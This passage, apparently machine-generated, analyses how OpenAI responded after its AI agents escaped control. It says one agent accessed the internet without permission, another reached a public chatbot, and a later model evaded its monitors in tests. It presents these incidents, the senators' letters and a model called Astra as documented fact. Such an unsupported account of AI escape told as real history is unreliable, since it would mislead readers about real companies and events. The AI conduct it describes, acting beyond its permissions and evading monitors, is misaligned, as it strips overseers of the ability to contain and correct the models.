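OpenAI reacted much more strongly to similar warnings after the break-in became public than before. In late May its staff saw an agent access the internet without permission, and its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. Each time, testing continued or soon resumed. After one agent reached a public chatbot in September, OpenAI halted most work on its strongest models until 1 October.

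Besides facing public exposure, OpenAI had by September seen how badly an escape could end, and it might have tightened its controls even if the break-in had stayed secret. But Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while", and those incidents had not led OpenAI to stop training. This makes it more likely that outside attention, or the prospect of it, accounted for some of the difference.

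The changes have also lasted beyond the initial backlash. OpenAI reported in November that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release. It said stricter requirements were slowing its releases. OpenAI could have chosen less disruptive measures if it had only wanted to calm its critics.

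Astra's release is the main evidence against reputation as a check on OpenAI. The company released it six weeks after admitting to the break-in, before it had satisfied Casar or lifted the hold on its largest training run. This was a favourable moment for public pressure to stop a dangerous release, but OpenAI's new controls applied mostly to how it built and tested models, and it kept launching products even while training was stopped. Its disclosures were also selective. The technical report came more than a month after the break-in, the outside investigators saw mainly one week of transcripts, and others had to discover the German website.

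One can defend the release of Astra because OpenAI had tested the model more thoroughly than its predecessors, let businesses prepare, and kept control of the weights. If Astra really was less likely to misbehave than Sol, replacing Sol may even have reduced some risks. But this defence depends on OpenAI's own tests, which its critics could not repeat.

The pressure seems to have made OpenAI more careful about letting its models escape again, which is valuable because an escape could do serious harm. Another escape was also the failure most likely to embarrass the company, since the previous one had an identifiable victim, date and culprit. Reduced monitorability had hurt nobody that the public knew of. Two senators wrote letters about it, but in November OpenAI released another model that was better at evading its monitors in some tests.
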